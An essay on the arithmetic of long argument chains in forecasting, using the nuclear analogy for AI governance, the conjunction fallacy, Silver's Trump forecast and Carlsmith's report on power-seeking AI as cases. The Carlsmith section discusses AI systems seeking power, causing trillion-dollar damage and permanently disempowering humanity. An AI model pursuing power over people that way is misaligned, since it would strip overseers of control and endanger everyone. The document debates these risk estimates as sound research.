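As the chain gets longer, the forecast falls towards 0.2 rather than zero. This is the probability the forecaster would have given without the chain, ideally from a base rate. Finding a weak link in an argument for disaster therefore only justifies returning to that earlier estimate, which may still be alarming. People often wrongly conclude that the disaster won't happen.

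The same arithmetic applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 2 percent if a four-link chain of analogies holds and 20 percent if it fails. If each link has a 0.8 chance of holding, the whole chain has a 0.41 chance, and the forecast is 0.41 × 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.2, or about 13 percent.

A long chain also requires more confidence in each link than people tend to expect. To be 80 percent sure that all four links hold, a forecaster needs to be almost 95 percent sure of each. Multiplying the probabilities can make an argument look weaker than it is, for instance when someone splits one step into several, but it is a useful check for anyone who never does it.

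### When the links supply quantities

Some chains produce an amount instead of a yes or no. In this invented example, a forecaster wants to know what it would cost each year to inspect the world's largest data centres under a treaty, and borrows most of the figures from nuclear inspections:

500 sites × 40 inspector-days per site × $2,000 per day × 2.5 for laboratories and administration = $100 million

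Suppose each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of 2, meaning that about two times in three the truth lies between half the estimate and double. The error of the product depends on whether the four errors tend to go in the same direction:

typical error of the product = σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of estimates, σ is the typical error of each, and ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. The formula works on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. Errors can be measured in doublings, so an error of one is a factor of 2 and an error of two is a factor of 4. Under the square root, the term n comes from each estimate's own error, and n(n−1)ρ comes from what each pair of errors has in common.

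| Correlation between errors | Typical error in doublings | As a factor | Range for the $100 million estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | √4 = 2 | 4 | $25 million to $400 million |
| 0.5 | √10 = 3.2 | 9 | $11 million to $900 million |
| 1 (all lean the same way) | √16 = 4 | 16 | $6 million to $1.6 billion |

Independent errors partly cancel, because one estimate may be too high while another is too low. Four errors of a factor of 2 therefore typically combine into an error of a factor of 4. Critics who multiply the worst case for every step get a factor of 16, which overstates the likely error unless the errors share a cause.

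Taking several numbers from one source case is convenient, but it makes their errors go in the same direction. That probably happens in this example. If data centres are harder to inspect than nuclear sites, the forecaster's figures for inspector-days, the specialists' daily rate and the laboratory allowance are all too low.

### Likeness does not carry over

In 1977 Amos Tversky gave an example of why similarity can't carry along a chain of comparisons. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands. Cuba was similar to Russia because both had communist governments. But Jamaica and Russia weren't similar at all. Each comparison is reasonable, but the argument fails because the second relies on a different feature from the first.

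This mistake is easy to make in debates about AI because the word "nuclear" covers both weapons and power stations. AI may resemble nuclear weapons in the military advantage it offers, and nuclear weapons resemble nuclear power stations in the physics they use. These similarities don't add up to a reason to regulate AI like a power station. There may be good reasons to do that, but they would have to come from comparing AI with power stations directly.

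Correlations behave in a similar way. Suppose a school adds each pupil's maths mark to their French mark, and that the two marks are unrelated and equally spread out. Maths marks will have a correlation of about 0.7 with the total, and the total will have the same correlation with French marks, but knowing a pupil's maths mark won't help predict their French mark.

In general, if A and B have a correlation of r₁, and B and C have a correlation of r₂, then the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in this range:

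r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For two links of 0.7 this is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from −0.02 to 1. The two links don't even guarantee that A and C go together rather than being slightly opposed. More links make it worse:

| Number of links | Lowest end-to-end correlation if each link is 0.7 | If each link is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.23 |

The highest possible end-to-end correlation is 1 in every case, so even a chain of four very strong links is compatible with almost any value. The true value will usually lie well inside these limits. If the cases are connected only through their neighbours, the end-to-end correlation is the product of the links, which is 0.24 for four links of 0.7 and 0.66 for four links of 0.9. The match with analogies is also loose, because nobody can measure the correlation between AI and the atom bomb, but the practical advice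 is the same. A forecaster should write down the feature each link relies on and, if that feature changes between links, compare the two ends directly.

### Why parallel comparisons behave differently

Suppose the four estimates had all been answers to one question, such as the total cost of inspection, with one estimate each from nuclear treaties, chemical weapons inspections, aviation safety and bank audits. The forecaster could then average them. On the logarithmic scale, the error of the average is the chain formula divided by n:

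typical error of the average = σ√((1 + (n−1)ρ)/n)

If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the average of four estimates is typically off by a factor of only 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.7, and if the errors are perfectly correlated it is 2, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. At a correlation of 0.5, four comparisons are therefore off by a factor of 9 when chained and 1.7 when averaged.

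Averaging also has a limit. As n grows, the typical error approaches σ√ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand comparisons would leave an error of about 1.6. Goodwin and colleagues' sales forecasts for electronic goods appear to show this limit, since averaging all 23 earlier products worked no better than averaging the five most similar. The formula would roughly match their results if the correlation between errors were a little under 0.6, though it uses a slightly different measure of error.

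A forecaster can't average the links of a chain, but can draw on several parallel comparisons for each link. To judge whether states will agree to limit AI, for example, a forecaster can look at treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles as well as the nuclear one, although this doesn't make the chain any shorter.

### From the bomb to an inspectorate for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, is one of several recent works that build policy on the nuclear case. Another is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The NPT is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968, which limits the spread of the bomb. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The work compares training an AI with enriching uranium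 and proposes an agreement on chips and an international agency to match. It is a proposal and doesn't predict that states will accept it. Turned into a forecast, the reasoning would look like this:

```
Nuclear weapons:  AI is dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are
        ↓ so governments will want to limit it
Uranium:          governments can control chips as they control uranium
        ↓ so they have something to limit
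The NPT:          states will agree, as they did on non-proliferation
        ↓ so there will be a treaty to enforce
The IAEA:         an agency can verify that states comply
        ↓ so
OUTCOME:          in fifteen years, no more than ten countries
                  will have the most dangerous kinds of AI
```

The number ten comes from the history of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them by the 1970s. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

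#### Is AI dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are?

Vermeer finds some real similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both have military and peaceful uses, both require much expertise, and some people believe that either could threaten humanity. Hatz finds that the scale of the possible harm often leads researchers to the nuclear case, since few other technologies have posed a global risk.

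But Vermeer also notes that planners could describe a nuclear war in detail, down to the number of warheads and the winter that might follow. When he wrote, scenarios of AI catastrophe were far less rigorous. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of attempts to control the atom bomb between 1944 and 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) similarly note that the dangers of a bomb are easy to understand, whereas AI accidents can seem subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic.

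Zaidi and Dafoe also think that AI accidents are probably harder to prevent, because AI, unlike a bomb, is an adaptive, intelligent system. So AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and still frighten governments less, which matters because the rest of the chain depends on what governments believe. Diplomats discussed the bomb after the world had seen Hiroshima, but according to several works in Hatz's review, AI has probably not produced comparable agreement about the risk.

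#### Can governments control chips as they control uranium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because both take intricate manufacturing and more computing power makes an AI more capable much as more fissile material can make a larger explosion. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can locate them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that few organisations have enough computing power to build advanced AI, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* gives the example of a 960-megawatt campus next to a nuclear power plant, where inspectors could monitor either the campus or the plant.

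However, individual chips are harder to detect than uranium, and according to the Bulletin's article, AI also lacks the sharp line that separates civil from military nuclear programmes. The same chips can train a weapon or a medical assistant, so a government that restricts them will also restrict ordinary business. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was easier to control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting industry. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.

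The history of uranium is also less encouraging than this link requires. After the war, the United States secretly tried to monopolize the world's high-grade deposits. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union had only poor ore and that using it quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". In one war plan, American planners assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe tell this story to explain why American officials weren't more worried about an arms race. It is also a warning about controlling inputs, because scarce uranium didn't stop a determined great power, though later controls may have done much more to hold back smaller countries.

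Governments couldn't undo the loss of nuclear secrets, so efforts against proliferation concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Vermeer writes that the nuclear model will be of limited use if AI has no physical asset that governments can control in the same way. He cites the American government's failed attempt to restrict the spread of open-source encryption software as a warning, and so advises against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Chips are easier to control than weights, but controlling them can't recall a model once someone has released it.

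#### Will states agree?

The 1968 NPT is one of two obvious source cases. The other is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946 and which would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear activities. Negotiations over the plan failed by the end of that year. Whether a forecaster expects agreement or deadlock will depend on which case they start from.

Because the plan is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe look less at its outcome than at why people acted as they did. They conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy probably would not have saved it. One obstacle was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could have kept making bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Americans were asking the Soviets to show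 their only two cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

A second obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Stalin was also determined to have a bomb, and many American officials valued their monopoly more than an agreement. Some of these reasons are specific to 1946, but the problem with inspections could easily recur with AI.

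According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND say the NPT succeeded because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from joining them. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. This account is plausible, and it implies a delay, since the treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima.

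Other differences affect this link in both directions. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the Americans and Soviets had, and had fewer directly opposed interests. They also suggest that a more equal balance of power could have helped in 1946, and the United States and China are closer to equal in AI than the superpowers were then, when only one had the bomb. But more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, while nobody can see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government that agreed to stop building more capable AI would therefore give up more.

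#### Can an agency verify the agreement?

Hatz finds that researchers often discuss the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software changes faster than institutions, and private companies develop most of it. Several of the works she reviews conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake. The most hopeful is by Baker, who studied successes and failures in nuclear verification. He thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance.

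Because of that condition, this link depends on the one about chips. If a government can build a dangerous system with unregistered chips, inspectors will be checking the wrong places.

Agreement and verification can also conflict. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that governments adopted the instruments against proliferation that they were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. If the same happens with AI, the treaty that states sign will probably be easier to cheat on than the one its designers wanted. A forecaster has to estimate the chance that inspections work under a treaty that rival powers have signed, which may be lower than the chance under an ideal treaty.

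The four links also draw on different parts of nuclear history. The comparison about danger relies on the weapons, the one about chips on an industrial material, the one about agreement on the diplomacy of the 1960s, and the one about verification on an agency founded in 1957. Hatz similarly observes that the "nuclear analogy" in the literature as a whole is many different analogies. As with Jamaica and Russia, using the same word in each comparison doesn't make AI and the bomb more alike.

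The proposals may still be worthwhile, since a government might sensibly work on chip controls even if it expects a treaty to fail. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors. Whether expectations are inflated depends on how probable the whole chain is.

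### An illustrative calculation

The following inputs are guesses to illustrate the calculation and don't come from the works above. Each is the probability that a link holds if the earlier ones do.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments come to see AI as comparably dangerous | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| They can control chips well enough | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The main powers agree on limits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
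| An agency can verify the agreement | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **All four** | **0.005** | **0.05** | **0.35** |

Even with the high inputs, the chain has less than a 50 percent chance of holding. With the middle inputs, which put two of the links at 50 percent and one higher, the chance is about 5 percent.

To get a forecast, we also need the probability of the outcome if the chain holds and if it fails. Suppose that if all four links hold, the probability that no more than ten countries will have the most dangerous AI is 0.9. The probability if the chain fails is much harder to guess. It could be fairly high, because the cost of chips and electricity might stop most countries from building such AI with or without a treaty. It could also be very low, because one released model would be enough to spread the technology everywhere. The next table shows the forecast for three possible values of this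 second probability.

| Probability if the chain breaks | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 64% |

The forecasts run from 5 to 64 percent. With the middle inputs and a value of 0.2, all four analogies together raise the forecast by only four percentage points. Changing the value from 0.05 to 0.5 raises it by 43 points. So the forecast depends most on how quickly dangerous AI would spread if nobody managed to control it, a question the nuclear comparison hardly helps answer.

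Improving the weakest link helps most. With the middle inputs and a value of 0.2, making agreement, the weakest link, certain would raise the forecast from 24 to 32 percent. Making any one of the other links certain would raise it only to between 25 and 27 percent. In this case, it would help least to collect more evidence of danger, which people who already find AI frightening may be tempted to do.

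The low and high columns show the results if the forecaster is too optimistic about all four links or too pessimistic about all four. Reporting this wide range makes sense because a person who likes the nuclear comparison will probably overrate every link. If the errors were independent, they would be unlikely to all go in the same direction, and a narrower range would be reasonable.

The figure of 0.9 may also be too high. Nuclear weapons spread slowly while the NPT was in force, but other causes may have contributed. For example, some American allies may have felt no need for a bomb of their own because the United States had promised to defend them. We can't observe the same period without the treaty, so we can't be sure how much of the slow spread was due to it.

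### How people judge chains in experiments

People don't usually do this multiplication, and experiments suggest that their intuitive estimates are poor. In a study published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for the single draw.

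Participants also made the opposite mistake when one success was enough. Most preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent were red, although that bet would win 52 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people make both mistakes because they start from the probability of one step and adjust it too little. A forecaster who does this with a chain will end up with an estimate between 0.8 and 0.41 instead of going all the way down to 0.41.

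Choosing a 48 percent chance over a 50 percent chance is a small mistake, so Bar-Hillel's experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size. The participants also knew every probability exactly. Forecasters don't know the chance that governments will agree to limit AI, so a good story can influence their estimates more.

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman showed that a good story can lead people to misjudge probability. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer. It can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

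Some critics think the students misunderstood the question. A person who sees the two options together might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the popular answer sensible. This may well account for some of the 85 percent.

Another experiment in the same work avoids the problem, because no participant saw both options. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second. The more detailed event can't be more probable, but its mean estimate was more than three times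 as high.

The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Chains of analogies about AI appeal in the same way. If AI is dangerous, governments have a reason to control chips; if they control chips, a treaty could work; and if there is a treaty, there is a reason to have inspectors. Each added step makes the story more coherent but less probable as a whole. The analysts' mistake is very close to the one that such a chain encourages, but no experiment described here tested a chain of historical analogies, so nobody should use the factor of three to correct a forecast about AI.

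People seem to make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. In the same research, Tversky and Kahneman asked about a health survey of men. When they asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25 percent did.

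A forecaster can use the same method on the nuclear chain by imagining 100 possible futures. With the middle inputs, governments come to see AI as comparably dangerous in 70 of them. In 35 of those 70, they can also control chips. In about 10 of those 35, the main powers agree on limits, and in about 5 of those 10, an agency can verify the agreement. In the other 95 futures, the spread of dangerous AI depends on something outside the chain.

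## When a long chain of reasoning is stronger than it looks

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps protects people from a persuasive story, but it can also make almost anything look improbable. In what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, someone lists the stages that an outcome supposedly has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people can do this to nearly any claim, including ones that turn out to be true.

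### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. The stages were the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each one. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent, he put the chance of nomination at 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination the following year.

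That alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance do happen. Arbital points to a more specific error. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and Silver's figures gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, gave him 75 percent.

Silver knew that the probability of each later stage has to assume that Trump passed the earlier ones. But it is hard to imagine a surprise and then change one's mind as much as the real surprise would require. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that Trump's support is a bubble, in which case he has a 40 percent chance at each stage. There is a 20 percent chance that it is solid, in which case he has a 90 percent chance at each. His chance at the first stage is then exactly 50 percent (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2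 × 0.9). Every stage he passes makes it more likely that the support is solid, so his chances improve:

| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 87% |
| **All six** | **11%** |

Both calculations start from 50 percent, but this one gives 11 percent instead of 1.6. Once Trump has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72 percent. That is close to the market price only because of the numbers chosen, but it shows that someone could have doubted Trump in August and still expected him to win if he reached March. The gap between Silver's 25 percent and the market's 75 percent probably overstates Silver's error a little, since traders also knew how many delegates Trump had won and which rivals had dropped out.

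Silver's list also included a stage that Trump could skip. The endgame was a fight at the party convention, which didn't happen because Trump won so many delegates. Leaving out that stage would have doubled the estimate to about 3 percent.

The other problem is that people don't like to give probabilities near 1, perhaps especially if they have read about overconfidence. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent will give any ten-step argument a probability of 11 percent or less, however sound it is. Yet the market's 75 percent required roughly an 80 percent chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that the convention would then accept him. A sceptic can also lower the result at will by dividing the same events into more stages.

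Silver had a different explanation. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he thought his main error was expressing "subjective odds" as percentages without building a statistical model. In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he still thought that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". Such a figure can come from counting earlier candidates of Trump's type. Silver found six or eight, and all had lost. If every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the next candidate's chance is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number who failed. That gives 12.5 percent after six failures and 10 percent after eight.

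Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was unimpressed by the revision, which he said "goes high enough to reduce embarrassment, but stays low to retain credibility". One of his readers thought it absurd to put Trump in a class with Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Herman Cain. In January, Wang had relied on opinion polls, which pointed clearly to Trump. One election isn't enough to show that polls are always the better guide, but in this case they did better than either the six stages or the reference class. Polls measure opinion directly, and forecasters have no comparable measurement for the future of AI.

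### Is it wrong to multiply?

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps happened. The errors in Silver's forecast came from the numbers he multiplied and the steps he listed. Yudkowsky thinks that if even Silver couldn't use this method safely, nobody should try, but that goes too far.

Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would almost certainly have very cheap computers. He had also considered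 other routes to revival, but put physical revival below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect a frozen body are toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

Kaufman admits that his first version was flawed. It had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He later corrected this. The fault was easy to find because he had listed his steps, which readers could not have checked if he had given only a low figure.

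Kaufman's best evidence for multiplying comes from business. Companies estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying the share who visit a website, the share of visitors who sign up and the share of those who pay. Kaufman says these estimates do much better than a single guess. But the companies can count people at every step, so their success is only weak evidence that multiplying works when every number is a guess. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. They are needed to settle the dispute, because Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own, which nobody can check yet, are a very small sample.

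### A technology needs only one route

A list of necessary steps is most misleading when people can get around them. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern Branwen argues that critics of a technology usually show that one way of building it won't work, then conclude that nobody will build it. But a technology fails only if every way of building it fails. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their machine would never fly like a bird, but it wouldn't have followed that people would never fly. Engineers eventually reached the limit of how small they could make a vacuum tube, but computers kept improving because transistors replaced the tubes. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing material for the first atomic bombs in parallel, because it needed only one of them to work.

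If five independent routes to a technology each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.41, about four times the chance for a single route.

Independence matters a great deal here. Five designs for an AI system might all need much cheaper electricity, for instance, and would then all fail together if it didn't arrive. In the table below, each route still has a 0.1 chance overall, but part of the difficulty is an obstacle that all five share:

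| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Each route's chance after that | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared) | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 (everything shared) | 1 | 0.10 |

Extra routes can't raise the result above the first column. In the third row, a hundred routes would give 0.2 at most. Branwen accepts this and gives an example from genetics. One proposed way of selecting embryos over many generations depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. Researchers can already write DNA by several competing methods, so he expected them to produce a complete human genome first. He also accepts arguments from the laws of physics, which block every route at once.

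He picked most of his examples from successes, so they have the same weakness as Miller's catalogue of disasters. Fusion power has had several rival designs since the 1950s, but no fusion plant supplies a grid yet. Having several possible routes also matters less when a forecast has a deadline. Thomas Edison could keep trying filaments until one worked, but a bet that he would have a lamp by a certain month would also have depended on how long each trial took.

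Branwen also uses cryonics as an example, but disagrees with Kaufman. He thinks a chain of 10 percent chances is invalid there because most of the steps have substitutes. For instance, a cryonics company could go bankrupt without anyone thawing the bodies. Kaufman looked for substitutes and found them very improbable. Both accept the same rule about counting routes, so they disagree about what freezing does to a brain and what future technology could repair.

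There are other routes to the nuclear chain's conclusion too. For example, one country could limit the spread of dangerous AI by restricting exports without a treaty. The probability of the outcome if the chain breaks has to include these routes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that people will permanently lose control of the world to AI by 2070. The report is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they would gain by having power over people. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

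| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
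| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

He had warned against taking the original figure too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive. He would have added only a percentage point or two for cases like this.

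Small changes to every premise have a large effect on the product. Suppose Carlsmith had raised each of his six probabilities by a tenth of its value, stopping at 100 percent for the last, which was already 95. His estimate would have grown by a factor of 1.70, from 5.1 to 8.7 percent. He could have nearly doubled it, to 10 percent, without seriously changing his mind about any one premise, by making the last premise certain and raising each of the others by about 13 percent of its value, for example from 40 to 45 percent.

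#### Does the structure favour a low answer?

Nate Soares thinks a long chain of reasoning can be stronger than it looks. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each step drift towards 50 percent on each one, and so towards 1 in 2ⁿ for a chain of n steps. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's six-step argument and his three-premise version both came to 5 percent. Soares notes that this is between 1.5 and 12.5 percent, and suspects that the format largely produced it.

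Soares tested this on himself. He got 77 percent with the three-premise version and 69 percent with all six premises, although he was describing the same beliefs. He had predicted that the longer list would give the lower figure. This is only one person's quick estimate, but it suggests that the format can shift an answer by several points even for someone who is watching for the effect.

It can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, though, because they used the same format:

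| Three-premise version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **All three** | **5%** | **77%** |

Carlsmith's 35 and 20 percent aren't what we would expect from someone drifting towards 50. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so they may show only that he wanted the two versions to agree. But Soares differs from him by a factor of nearly five on the last premise alone, and a disagreement that large is about AI rather than arithmetic. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, later worked through the six premises and arrived at about 1 percent. They gave 5 percent to the fifth premise, that nearly all of humanity loses power, while Carlsmith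 gave it 40. The same format has produced answers from about 1 to 69 percent.

Soares has a stronger case on the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought the world might well recover from $1 trillion of damage, since people would see the danger. Soares replied that an AI able to do that much damage could probably also kill everyone. If so, anyone who assumes the fourth premise should give the fifth a much higher probability. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive and said he had been considering a change.

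Carlsmith's general reply is that some arguments do need many things to happen. For example, nobody should give a high probability to your winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one cause would make several steps succeed together, that cause should be its own premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be that he was a very good campaigner. In the invented example above, the first step is likewise whether his support was solid.

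#### The same risk from the other side

Carlsmith tried to guard against biased framing by restating the argument as a case for survival, which put the chance of survival at 95 percent. Soares thought this didn't help, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. A forecaster who gave 50 percent to each of six premises would get a survival chance of 63 in 64. Soares argued that a true reversal would list the things survival requires, and he offered at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He gave these illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

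Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. He is right, and the same objection applies to treating his own six premises as the only way to a catastrophe. The two chains give 5 percent for catastrophe and 22.5 percent for survival, so more than 70 percent of the probability is in neither. A forecaster who writes out both chains will see this gap and have to decide which steps weren't necessary.

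### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished two ways of thinking that bear on how much to trust any such product. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, the person works out what each of several perspectives implies about the question and limits the influence of any one, especially a very uncertain one.

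Suppose that a long argument gives a 60 percent chance of some disaster, while a base rate, a survey of experts and a trend give 5, 10 and 15 percent. A sequence thinker who finds the argument convincing will report 60 percent. A cluster thinker might give the argument a weight of 0.1, because nobody has checked its steps, and the others 0.3 each, and report 15 percent. If someone then finds a mistake in the argument, and correcting it lowers its estimate from 60 to 20 percent, the sequence thinker's forecast falls by 40 points and the cluster thinker's by 4.

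The method also limits the error when a chain's estimate is too low. If Silver had given his six-stage estimate a small weight alongside the polls, his forecast would have been well above 2 percent.

Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for making decisions, but he valued sequence thinking for finding new ideas and for letting other people see where they disagree. That division seems sensible. Cluster thinking has its own faults, since the weights are a matter of judgement and people can choose them to protect an opinion. The perspectives may also share a mistake, as when several analogies all assume AI will remain a tool. The first person to notice a real new danger may have one good argument against several perspectives based on a past without it. It is better to check the steps of such an argument, because giving it a low weight is a reasonable default only until somebody has checked them.

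Carlsmith felt that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he knew that most of the people he talked to about AI had come to the subject because it worried them. He says he tried to allow for these doubts in the six probabilities, but readers can't tell how much he lowered each one. Reporting the doubts separately from the chain would have been clearer.

### Are technical models analogies too?

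If chained analogies are fragile, people could stop using analogies. Matthew Barnett comes close to proposing this when he asks people to argue from how AI systems work. Some readers replied that this wouldn't help, because technical arguments also depend on analogies. One pointed out that Barnett himself expected AIs to be "born directly into our society", which suggests children and makes it sound natural that they will grow up friendly. Barnett answered that he had marked that passage as a picture, not an argument. The reader thought a hidden comparison was worse than an open one, because opponents have to find it in the technical language before they can challenge it. Another reader doubted that anyone can think about something new without analogies.

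The readers are right about Carlsmith's chain. None of his six premises mentions a historical case, but when he and Soares argued about whether the world would respond to a first AI disaster, both relied on them. Soares noted that governments hadn't banned risky virus research after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, nuclear accidents that did provoke a strong reaction. The probability of that premise depends partly on which of these cases AI resembles. Writing "40 percent" instead hides the comparison without making it more accurate.

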